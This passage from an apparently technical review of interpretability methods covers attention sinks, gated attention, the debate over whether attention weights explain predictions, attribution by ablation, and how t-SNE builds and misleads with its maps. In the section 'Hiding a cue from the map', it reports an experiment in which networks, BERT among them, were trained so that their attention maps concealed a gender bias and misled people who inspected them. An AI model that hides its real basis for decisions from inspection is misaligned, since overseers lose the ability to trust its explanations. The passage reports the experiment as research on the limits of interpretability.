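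These large-norm tokens contain little information about their own patch. A linear model identified their position in the image 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens. But they contain a lot of information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues classified photographs of aircraft from a single randomly chosen token, accuracy was 79.1% with a large-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Unlike BERT's separators, which add little, these tokens seem to be redundant patches that the network reuses as storage.

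This makes high attention on the background especially hard to interpret. In the wolf and husky example, the misleading cue was snow, and storage tokens form in uniform areas like it. High attention on snow could mean that the classifier relies on snow, or that the network has stored information about the animal there. Gradients can help distinguish the two cases. *DEX-AR* (2026) reports that in models that describe images, storage tokens have large attention weights but negligible gradients for the predicted word.

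To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. After training with registers, the large-norm patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. A method that finds objects using the network's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs, but registers made it slightly worse when it used another network, OpenCLIP.

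*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to trained networks without retraining them. Newer designs such as *ViT-5* (2026) include registers from the start, and their maps are reportedly cleaner. In both cases the storage moves to the registers, which a map of the image leaves out, so the map no longer shows all of the attention.

### Gated attention and other designs

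One way to avoid attention sinks in language models is to let a head's weights sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues tested a version of the softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. If three tokens each have a score of −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, and the modified one 0.04. In their small models, this only partly reduced the dependence on the first tokens. Adding a trainable sink token to the start of every training text worked better.

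Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged and reduces the head's output afterwards. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the gate for head h as

g_h(x) = σ(x · W_h)

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token being updated, W_h is a learned set of weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the head's output by the resulting number, called the gate. A gate near 0 switches the head off for that token without requiring an attention sink.

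Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average weight on the first token:

| Gate | Weight on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On the head's output, one gate per entry | 4.8% |
| On the head's output, one gate per head | 7.3% |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
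| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% |
| On the head's output, same for every input | 36.4% |
| On the head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

In one layer of the model without gates, the first token received 83% of the attention, and the best gate reduced this to 4%. Gates that can't close worked worst, which fits the idea that attention sinks, such as this first token, are a way of switching heads off. The gate also has to depend on the token being updated and differ between heads.

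A gated model has a cleaner attention map, but the map doesn't show the gate. Each row of the map still sums to 1, so a head may give a word a weight of 0.9 while a gate of 0.02 removes almost all of the head's output. In a model without gates, readers can at least take a large weight on the first token as a sign that the head is probably inactive. For gated models, Kobayashi and colleagues' measure of contribution would have to include the gate as well as the weight and the length of the vector.

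In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters. Changing only the training objective removed almost the whole sink in their experiments, and they conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces sinks. That conclusion is too general, because Qiu and colleagues greatly reduced the sink by changing only the architecture, in models about 15,000 times as large.

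Rizwan and colleagues also describe Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters that accepts up to a million tokens. Only 24 of its 93 layers use gated softmax attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of the earlier tokens instead of computing a softmax-weighted average over all of them. A conventional attention map of Kimi K3 can therefore cover only about a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens.

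## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

People usually take an attention map over a text to mean that the network gave its answer because of the highlighted words. Several researchers tested this interpretation in 2019 and disagreed about the results. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each position. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states into one vector, and a classifier turns that vector into an answer.

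### Agreement and change

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that attention weights should meet two conditions if they explain a prediction:

- Agreement: the weights should correlate with other measures of how important each word is.
- Change: different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, a map of those other weights would explain the prediction equally well.

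They tested both conditions on networks that classified texts, answered questions about them or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

They compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and with the change in the output when they removed the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.34 means that the rankings agree on 67% of pairs. The last column of the table is for a network that processes each word separately. Where the table gives a range, it covers the different classes.

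| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, word removal | No context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
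| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

In the LSTM, attention correlated only weakly with the gradient and removal measures. The correlation between those two measures was about 0.2 to 0.25 higher on average.

To test whether different attention weights would change a prediction, Jain and Wallace altered only the attention weights of a trained network. They first shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

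They found such substitutes for many texts in every dataset, including texts where one word had a large weight. The hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights in these notes often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in them indicate the disease very reliably.

### Two tokens with the same value

Brunner and colleagues proved that very different weights can give the same output in a transformer, and the same can happen in these recurrent networks. The simplest case is two equal hidden states. If both are 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 2, and so does any other pair of weights that sums to 1.

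Two hidden states can be alike because two words in the text have the same meaning, such as "awful" and "terrible". A map that highlights only "awful" then leaves out "terrible", which is also evidence. The states can also be alike because the LSTM has copied information from "waste" to the position of "was". A map that highlights "was" is then misleading, because deleting "was" from the review would hardly matter, while deleting "waste" would change both states.

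Copying seems to explain much of what Jain and Wallace found, since agreement was far higher in the network that could not mix information between words. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite further evidence from Mohankumar and colleagues, who observed that an LSTM's hidden states are very similar across positions. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained the network to make these states differ, removing the highly weighted ones changed its decisions more easily.

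### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the network, regardless of which words those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

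"Is Attention Interpretable?" compared removing the most highly weighted sentence with removing a random one, in networks whose last attention step weights whole sentences. On questions from Yahoo Answers, 8.7% of answers changed when the top sentence was removed but not when the random one was, and 1.3% did the reverse. Neither removal changed the answer in 89.6% of cases, or in 84% to 88% of cases on the three review datasets. The top weight was therefore more informative than a random choice, but the network seldom needed the sentence it marked to reach the same answer.

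Serrano and Smith then removed states in order of attention weight until the answer changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight. If attention ranked the states correctly, no other order should change the answer with fewer removals. But in 10 of 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

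In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better. The gradient order also has an advantage in this test, because it uses information about the winning class. A sentence may get a large weight because it is evidence for a different class, in which case removing it would not change the answer. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance excludes such cases.

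### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the experiments with substitute weights. One objection is that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained network would produce those weights.

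Whether this objection succeeds depends on the claim being tested. Changing a fixed network's attention weights is a reasonable way to test whether its output depends on them, but only retraining can show whether a network could learn to make the same predictions while attending to other words.

They also object that attention provides "an explanation", not "the explanation", so a second one doesn't refute the first. A two-class network reduces a text to a single number, and an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same number. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses this argument to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, and checks the explanation by removing the most highly weighted sentences.

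### Four tests on six datasets

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention is informative in a particular network:

1. Replace the learned weights with equal ones and train the network again. If it does as well as before, it did not need attention.
2. Train the network several times from different random starting points (seeds) to see how much the weights vary by chance.
3. Use the LSTM's weights in a simpler network that processes each word without context. If they help, they contain information about which words matter.
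4. Train an adversary, a complete second network that copies the original's predictions while attending to different words.

The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The last three columns are for the simpler network with different fixed weights.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, LSTM's weights | Simple, adversary's weights |
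|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

Attention made almost no difference on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter left them out of the later tests. We can learn little about networks that need attention by shuffling the weights of one that doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case.

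Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks with different random seeds. The attention weights stayed similar across seeds on SST but varied widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's substitute weights for those notes less remarkable.

The adversaries, models trained to match the original's predictions using different attention weights, give the most direct evidence on whether a trained network could attend elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the difference between the two sets of weights on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (no overlap). On IMDb, an adversary with an average difference of 0.615 had an F1 of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. On the diabetes task, a difference of 0.409 did not lower F1, but at a difference of 0.646, it fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

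The objection about retraining does not apply to the IMDb result, because this adversary is a trained network that makes nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such networks exist and that this should worry anyone who wants one true explanation from attention. They also stress that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerated how easily the weights can change without affecting the predictions.

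"Attention is not not Explanation" defends attention mainly with results from the simpler network. The LSTM's weights improved that network's performance on all four datasets, while the adversary's weights made it worse than equal weights did on IMDb and SST. This shows that ordinary training produces weights that tend to pick out useful words, but not that the LSTM's own predictions depended on those words. An adversary could move information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attend to that state. Its weights would correctly show which hidden state it read, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was".

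### Hiding a cue from the map

An adversary can also train a network so that its attention maps conceal a misleading cue. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes a 2020 experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including BERT, on data with a gender bias. The predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. A penalty during training reduced the attention to these words, but the networks continued to use them. People who saw the resulting attention maps wrongly believed that the networks were unbiased.

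Pruthi and colleagues produced this result on purpose, so it does not show how often ordinary training hides a cue. But Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which only a known part of the input determines the answer, and found that ordinary training can also produce accurate networks whose attention does not reveal that part. An attention map that does not highlight a suspected cue is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

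### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, several can coexist, so finding substitute weights doesn't refute the original explanation. If it has to be faithful, they agree that it is a problem when very different weights give the same prediction. No experiment can settle which meaning is right, but someone looking for faults in a network needs a faithful explanation.

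The agreement premise is weaker than it appears. A low correlation with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are the better measure, and Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and other methods, and found little agreement among them. According to Bibal and colleagues, it concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by whether it agrees with others. The correlation with word removal is harder to dismiss, because removing a word directly tests whether the network's output depends on it.

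The premise that changing the attention weights should change the prediction fails when a text contains more evidence than the network needs. If "awful" and "terrible" are each enough for a negative prediction, moving weight from one to the other leaves the prediction the same, although both words support it. Jain and Wallace respond that a good explanation should then highlight both words, so on their view the original map is incomplete rather than false.

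How much the weights matter for each task can be tested. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the weights greatly reduced performance on tasks with two texts, such as translation, but not on classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues also found that attention correlated with other importance measures in the tasks with two texts. Jain and Wallace's results don't fit this pattern neatly, since their correlations for question answering, which also involves two texts, were among the lowest.

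Bastings and Filippova question why researchers use attention to explain predictions at all. The goal in most of these papers is to tell a developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Gradient, propagation and removal methods are designed for this and usually cover the whole computation from the words to the output. Attention covers only one step, and earlier layers may already have mixed information from different words by then. Using attention takes less compute, but a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova still think attention is worth studying to learn what individual heads do, and they warn that a list of word scores from any method explains little about a complex network.

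Bibal and colleagues reply that attention would be a convenient explanation if it could be made faithful, since the network already computes it. They also note that papers in the debate use different tasks and networks, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Predicting ablation effects in language models

These experiments mostly used networks with one attention layer. A modern language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers often average their weights as a shortcut. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) did this to study why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. In the cases with the strongest pressure to produce the word, the average weight on its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 for both outcomes. The averages therefore did not indicate why the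 model failed, although the weights in individual heads may have differed between failures and successes.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a better way to combine heads. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h in every layer. The score of a source s, which may be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the head's total weight on the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. Suppose one head gives sentence A a weight of 0.6 and sentence B 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average ranks B higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.35. If AT2 learns coefficients of 1 and 0 because only the weights of the head that favours A predict the model's behaviour, the scores become 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B.

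To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated random sets of tokens, meaning they stopped the model from attending to them. They recorded how the probability of the original response changed, and adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted these changes well. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After training, scoring a new response requires no ablations.

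In each ablation, every token had a one-half chance of being removed, which helps when evidence is duplicated. Suppose either of two sentences, A and B, is enough for the answer, so that the answer's probability is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing one sentence at a time has no effect, so both would seem irrelevant. With random removal, the average probability is 1 when A is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and the same holds for B, so both get credit.

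AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with 400 examples from each dataset. One measure was how much the probability of the response fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat scores based on average attention and on gradient size. It did about as well as a method that runs many new ablations for every example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

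In one example, Phi-3.5-mini processed a report on an American football game and output the distance of a player's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the response, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 gave high scores to the relevant tokens.

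So attention weights in these models contain information about which tokens matter, but readers can't see it in an average map. They need ablations to learn which heads to trust. AT2 is trained to predict the effects of ablations and is tested on the same task, so it is faithful only in that sense. Its advantage over gradients does not refute Bastings and Filippova, because the comparison used only the size of the gradients and not a method such as integrated gradients.

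### Removing heads and tracing their attention

Ablating heads instead of tokens shows which parts of the network matter. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) chose the six most important heads of a classifier by three different rules, separately for correct positive and correct negative predictions. Removing them lowered the F1 score by only 0.007 to 0.015. Unexpectedly, after the removal of one set chosen for its role in correct negatives, the classifier got 273 fewer positives right and 47 more negatives right.

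Removing a head can also have little effect because other heads do the same work. In models that describe images, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that many heads share the task of moving information from the image to the text. Because removing one head at a time reveals little, the researchers removed different combinations of 75% of the heads and estimated each head's contribution from the results.

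Neither a head's weights nor the effect of ablating it explains why the head attended to a particular token. Earlier heads help determine the query and key behind each weight, so removing one can change where later heads attend as well as what information they receive. Grimsley and colleagues, whom Bastings and Filippova cite, make the related objection that nobody can change attention in a network while keeping everything else the same.

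*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a partial solution. The researchers ran the model normally and recorded its attention weights, then removed a head and ran the model again with the recorded weights. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, and only the information at those positions changed. Comparing this with an ordinary ablation shows how much of a head's effect comes from redirecting later attention. The two methods gave similar results, which suggests that the removed heads acted mainly by passing on information rather than by changing where later heads attended.

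## How t-SNE draws its map

t-SNE draws its map by moving the dots, one per feature vector, around a plane until similar vectors tend to be neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, developed it from an older method called stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE).

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Let xᵢ be the feature vector of input i. For every other input j, the program computes the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

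p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which falls quickly as the distance grows. The denominator adds up the same expression over all points except i, so that i's probabilities sum to 1. The width σᵢ differs from point to point because a narrower curve suits denser regions of the data.

Users don't set the widths themselves. They choose one perplexity for the whole plot, and the program searches for the width that gives each point this perplexity:

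Perp = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the point's probabilities. Van der Maaten, in *t-SNE*, his web page about the method, compares perplexity to a fair die, which has a perplexity of k if it has k sides. A point that divides its probability equally among k neighbours also has a perplexity of k, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count. (The perplexity of a language model applies the same idea to possible next tokens.)

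Suppose a point has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 3:

| Width | Gaussian at distance 1 | Gaussian at distance 3 | Probabilities | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.011 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.607 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The point effectively has one neighbour with the narrow curve and nearly two, the maximum in this example, with the wide one. If the user asked for a perplexity of 1.5, the search would find a width of about 1.5. The search works because perplexity always rises with the width. Van der Maaten and Hinton stated this, and *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) proved it.

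Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for perplexity. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) recommends a value roughly equal to the expected cluster size, but this does not seem necessary. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a perplexity of 40 on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, about 600 per digit, and separated the ten digits almost perfectly.

The exact distances matter less than they appear to in the formula. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) report in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* that modern programs keep the probabilities only for each point's nearest neighbours, whose number is three times the perplexity, and set the rest to zero. When the three researchers instead gave each point's 15 nearest neighbours equal weight, the map of 70,000 handwritten digits hardly changed.

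The probabilities are not yet symmetric. An outlier may pick j as its likeliest neighbour while j has many closer points. The program therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points, n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

All the pᵢⱼ sum to 1. The values for each point sum to more than 1/(2n), so even an outlier noticeably influences the map.

### Similarities on the plane

Let yᵢ be the position of dot i. The program computes a similarity for each pair of dots with a different curve, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

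qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The denominator sums over all pairs of different dots, so the qᵢⱼ also sum to 1. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances.

The older SNE used a Gaussian on the plane too, and its dots crowded together in the middle because a plane has too little room. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have many more points at a moderate distance than the plane has room for. If the map shows small distances correctly, it has to place the moderately distant points much too far away. SNE then pulls each of them back only slightly, but there are so many that the combined pull draws the dots together and closes the gaps between clusters.

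The heavy tail lets moderately distant points sit far apart on the map without this pull. Before division by the total, two dots in the same place have a similarity of 1 under either curve. For a similarity of 0.5, the dots must be 0.83 apart under SNE's Gaussian and 1 apart under the t-distribution. For a similarity of 0.01, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9, so the t-distribution places the dots nearly five times as far apart. Close neighbours therefore stay close, while less similar points get much more room.

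### The cost of a bad map

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the similarities on the plane match those in the data:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

It is zero only if every qᵢⱼ equals its pᵢⱼ. Because each term is multiplied by pᵢⱼ, separating true neighbours costs more than joining strangers. Suppose two pairs of points, A and B, share all the probability:

- Both pairs are equally close in the data (0.5 and 0.5), but the map pulls B apart (0.99 and 0.01). The divergence is 1.61.
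- Only A is a close pair in the data (0.99 and 0.01), but the map draws both pairs equally close (0.5 and 0.5). The divergence is 0.64.

The penalty for the first error, drawing similar points far apart, grows without limit as the dots of B move apart. The penalty for the second, drawing dissimilar points close together, never exceeds 0.69, however dissimilar the points of B are.

For some data, a map will put points together that were not close in the data, whatever the cost function. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that when many points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, any method of drawing them on a plane will almost certainly put most dots each very close, relative to the size of the map, to the dot of a point that was not close in the data. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding under f-divergences* (2018) finds that the Kullback–Leibler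 divergence suits data with clusters but does rather poorly on continuous or hierarchical structure, and recommends comparing maps made with several other divergences.

### How the dots form clusters

The gradient of the cost with respect to a dot's position is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

The program moves each dot against its gradient. If pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the two dots are farther apart than the data implies, and they attract each other. If pᵢⱼ is smaller, they repel each other.

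The first bracket splits into an attraction from the pᵢⱼ term, which is appreciable only between neighbours in the data, and a repulsion from the qᵢⱼ term, which acts between all dots and depends only on their positions on the map. Points in a dense group have many neighbours in common and pull one another together. Two groups that share no neighbours only repel each other, so a gap opens between them. As a group contracts, the similarities between its dots rise and so does the repulsion, until the forces on every dot cancel out and the map settles.

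### Starting positions, exaggeration and step size

Van der Maaten and Hinton started from a tiny random cloud of dots and updated the positions 1,000 times:

yᵢ(t) = yᵢ(t−1) − η ∂C/∂yᵢ + m · (yᵢ(t−1) − yᵢ(t−2))

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. "Visualizing Data using t-SNE" starts it at 100 and lets the program adapt it. The paper prints a plus sign before η, which would drive neighbours apart. The momentum term adds a fraction m of the previous step, with m at 0.5 for the first 250 updates and 0.8 afterwards.

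They also multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 updates, a trick called early exaggeration. Current programs typically use a factor of 12 for 250 updates. The stronger attraction pulls each group into a tight clump with empty space around it, so the clumps can move past one another. When the exaggeration ends, the clumps expand and their inner structure appears.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters during the early exaggeration phase, and *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* gives a similar guarantee. But Li and Mossel point out that such proofs need an exaggeration factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, while in practice the factor stays at 12.

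The settings can determine whether t-SNE splits a cluster into pieces. Belkina, Ciccolella and colleagues (2019), in *Automated optimized parameters for T-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding improve visualization and analysis*, mapped a million bone marrow cells of known type. At the usual learning rate of 200, the clusters needed about 700 updates with exaggeration to form. When the researchers stopped exaggeration after 200 or 250 updates, single cell types broke into several islands, and in the 200-update run these were still separate after 3,000 updates in total. They recommend an initial learning rate equal to the number of cells divided by the exaggeration factor, here about 83,000. With rates of that order, 100 to 200 exaggerated updates were enough, and the final divergence was lower.

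Different random starts can produce the same clusters in different arrangements. Rotating or mirroring a map changes no distance between dots, so the divergence stays the same. The placement of clusters relative to one another is also largely arbitrary. If three clusters share no neighbours, the pᵢⱼ between them are practically zero, even if two of them are fairly similar in the data. The divergence is then nearly the same whichever pair is side by side, so the arrangement depends on the starting positions. Once the clusters have spread out, the program keeps that arrangement, because swapping two clusters would mean pushing one through another, which raises the divergence.

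Fixing the random seed makes a map repeatable, but its starting layout is still arbitrary. It is better to start from a scaled-down PCA plot, as Böhm and colleagues did in most of their experiments. This starting layout is the same every time and keeps some of the data's large-scale structure.

### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. It is linear and best preserves the large distances between dissimilar points, but it often preserves neighbourhoods poorly. Li and Mossel show that it can fail on ten clusters that are all equally far from one another. The clusters differ in nine equally important directions, and a PCA plot shows only two of them, whereas t-SNE separates the clusters. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods, as t-SNE does, but its clusters are usually more compact, with more white space between them. Böhm and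 colleagues traced this to UMAP sampling only a few repulsive forces at each update, which weakens repulsion overall. They obtained similar maps from t-SNE by keeping the attraction about four times as strong throughout. The wider gaps in a UMAP plot are therefore not evidence that the network separates its classes better.

### What the final divergence depends on

Programs report the divergence of the finished map. Van der Maaten considers it fine to run t-SNE ten times and keep the map with the lowest divergence, but only if every run uses the same data and perplexity.

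A simple case shows why both matter. Suppose every point has k equally likely neighbours, all of them mutual, so that pᵢⱼ is 1/(nk) for neighbours and zero for other pairs. A useless map with all its dots in one spot gives every pair the same qᵢⱼ, 1/(n(n−1)). Its divergence is

C = ln((n − 1) / k)

With 1,000 points and 30 neighbours each, this is 3.5. It falls to 2.3 with 100 neighbours and rises to 5.8 with 10,000 points and 30 neighbours, although the map is equally useless in all three cases.

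Cao and Wang (2017), in *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity*, report that the final divergence typically falls as perplexity rises, because the probabilities become more even and leave less structure to reproduce. Li and Mossel prove that, for n points, if the perplexity is at least n − 1, the best map puts every point in one spot, with zero divergence. In practice, users tend to get a shapeless ball, so Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, warn them to keep the perplexity below the number of points.

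To compare maps with different perplexities, Cao and Wang choose the perplexity that minimizes 2C + ln(n) · Perp/n, where C is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimizes, n is the number of data points, and the second term penalizes high perplexity. On three image datasets, the rule's choices came close to the preferences of people experienced with t-SNE. Cao and Wang have no formal derivation for the rule, and they designed it to choose a perplexity for one dataset, not to compare networks.

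*How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) shows that enlarging or shrinking a finished map also changes the divergence, even though the arrangement of the dots stays the same. This matters most when researchers use the divergence to compare t-SNE with other methods, whose maps may have very different scales.

Even for one dataset, the map with the lowest divergence may not be the most useful. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) dispute the common belief that a lower divergence means a better display of clusters. Van der Maaten also explains that very large numbers in the data can make the search for the widths fail, and the program then reports a tiny divergence for a bad map. Unscaled features could cause this.

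Comparing two networks breaks van der Maaten's condition even if both process the same photographs at the same perplexity. Each network produces its own feature vectors, so t-SNE computes a different set of pᵢⱼ for each, and the divergence measures how well a flat map can reproduce that set. This matters for studies that use the divergence to compare models trained on clean and faulty data. A network whose features vary in only two ways within each class may get a lower value than one that classifies better but whose features vary in ten ways, which no flat map can reproduce. The formula doesn't include the labels, so a network that has learned to separate the photographs cleanly into the wrong classes can also get a low value.

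## What can be read from a t-SNE plot

t-SNE tries to keep neighbouring points together, and its cost function puts little weight on anything else. Readers of its plots often draw further conclusions. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, 75 of which used t-SNE. Drawing on earlier experiments, they judged t-SNE suitable for finding a point's neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, the density of clusters or the separation of labelled classes. Researchers used it for the unsuitable tasks as well, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Of 12 practitioners in an interview study, three had used UMAP because they felt that reviewers might criticise a less popular method.

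### Whether the groups exist

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson mapped 500 random points from a single Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. The data contained no groups, but the map at perplexity 2 showed distinct clumps, so someone who adjusted the perplexity until clusters appeared would have picked the wrong map. The map at perplexity 30 showed an even cloud, which is fairly accurate because such points lie near the surface of a sphere at roughly equal spacing.

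t-SNE tends to show well-separated groups when the data contain them, and two theorems give conditions under which it must. Linderman and Steinerberger call a set of m of the n points a cluster if pᵢⱼ is at least 1/(10nm) for every pair in it. That is about a tenth of the value each pair would have if every point divided its probability evenly among the others in its cluster. If the points also have almost no probability on other clusters, and the exaggeration factor and step size suit the number of points, the cluster's dots draw together into a small ball during early exaggeration. Two balls could land on the same spot, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start. Many real plots do not meet the condition on pairs. At perplexity 30, current programs set pᵢⱼ to zero for all but about 90 neighbours of each point, so a cluster of several hundred points must contain pairs below the threshold.

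*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* rules out merging clusters under conditions on the distances themselves. Let b be a typical squared distance within a cluster, such that every point has at least 51% of its cluster within it. For some number γ, the data must meet three conditions:

- No two points in a cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ).
- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least 1 + γ ln n times the larger of the two clusters' b.
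- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.

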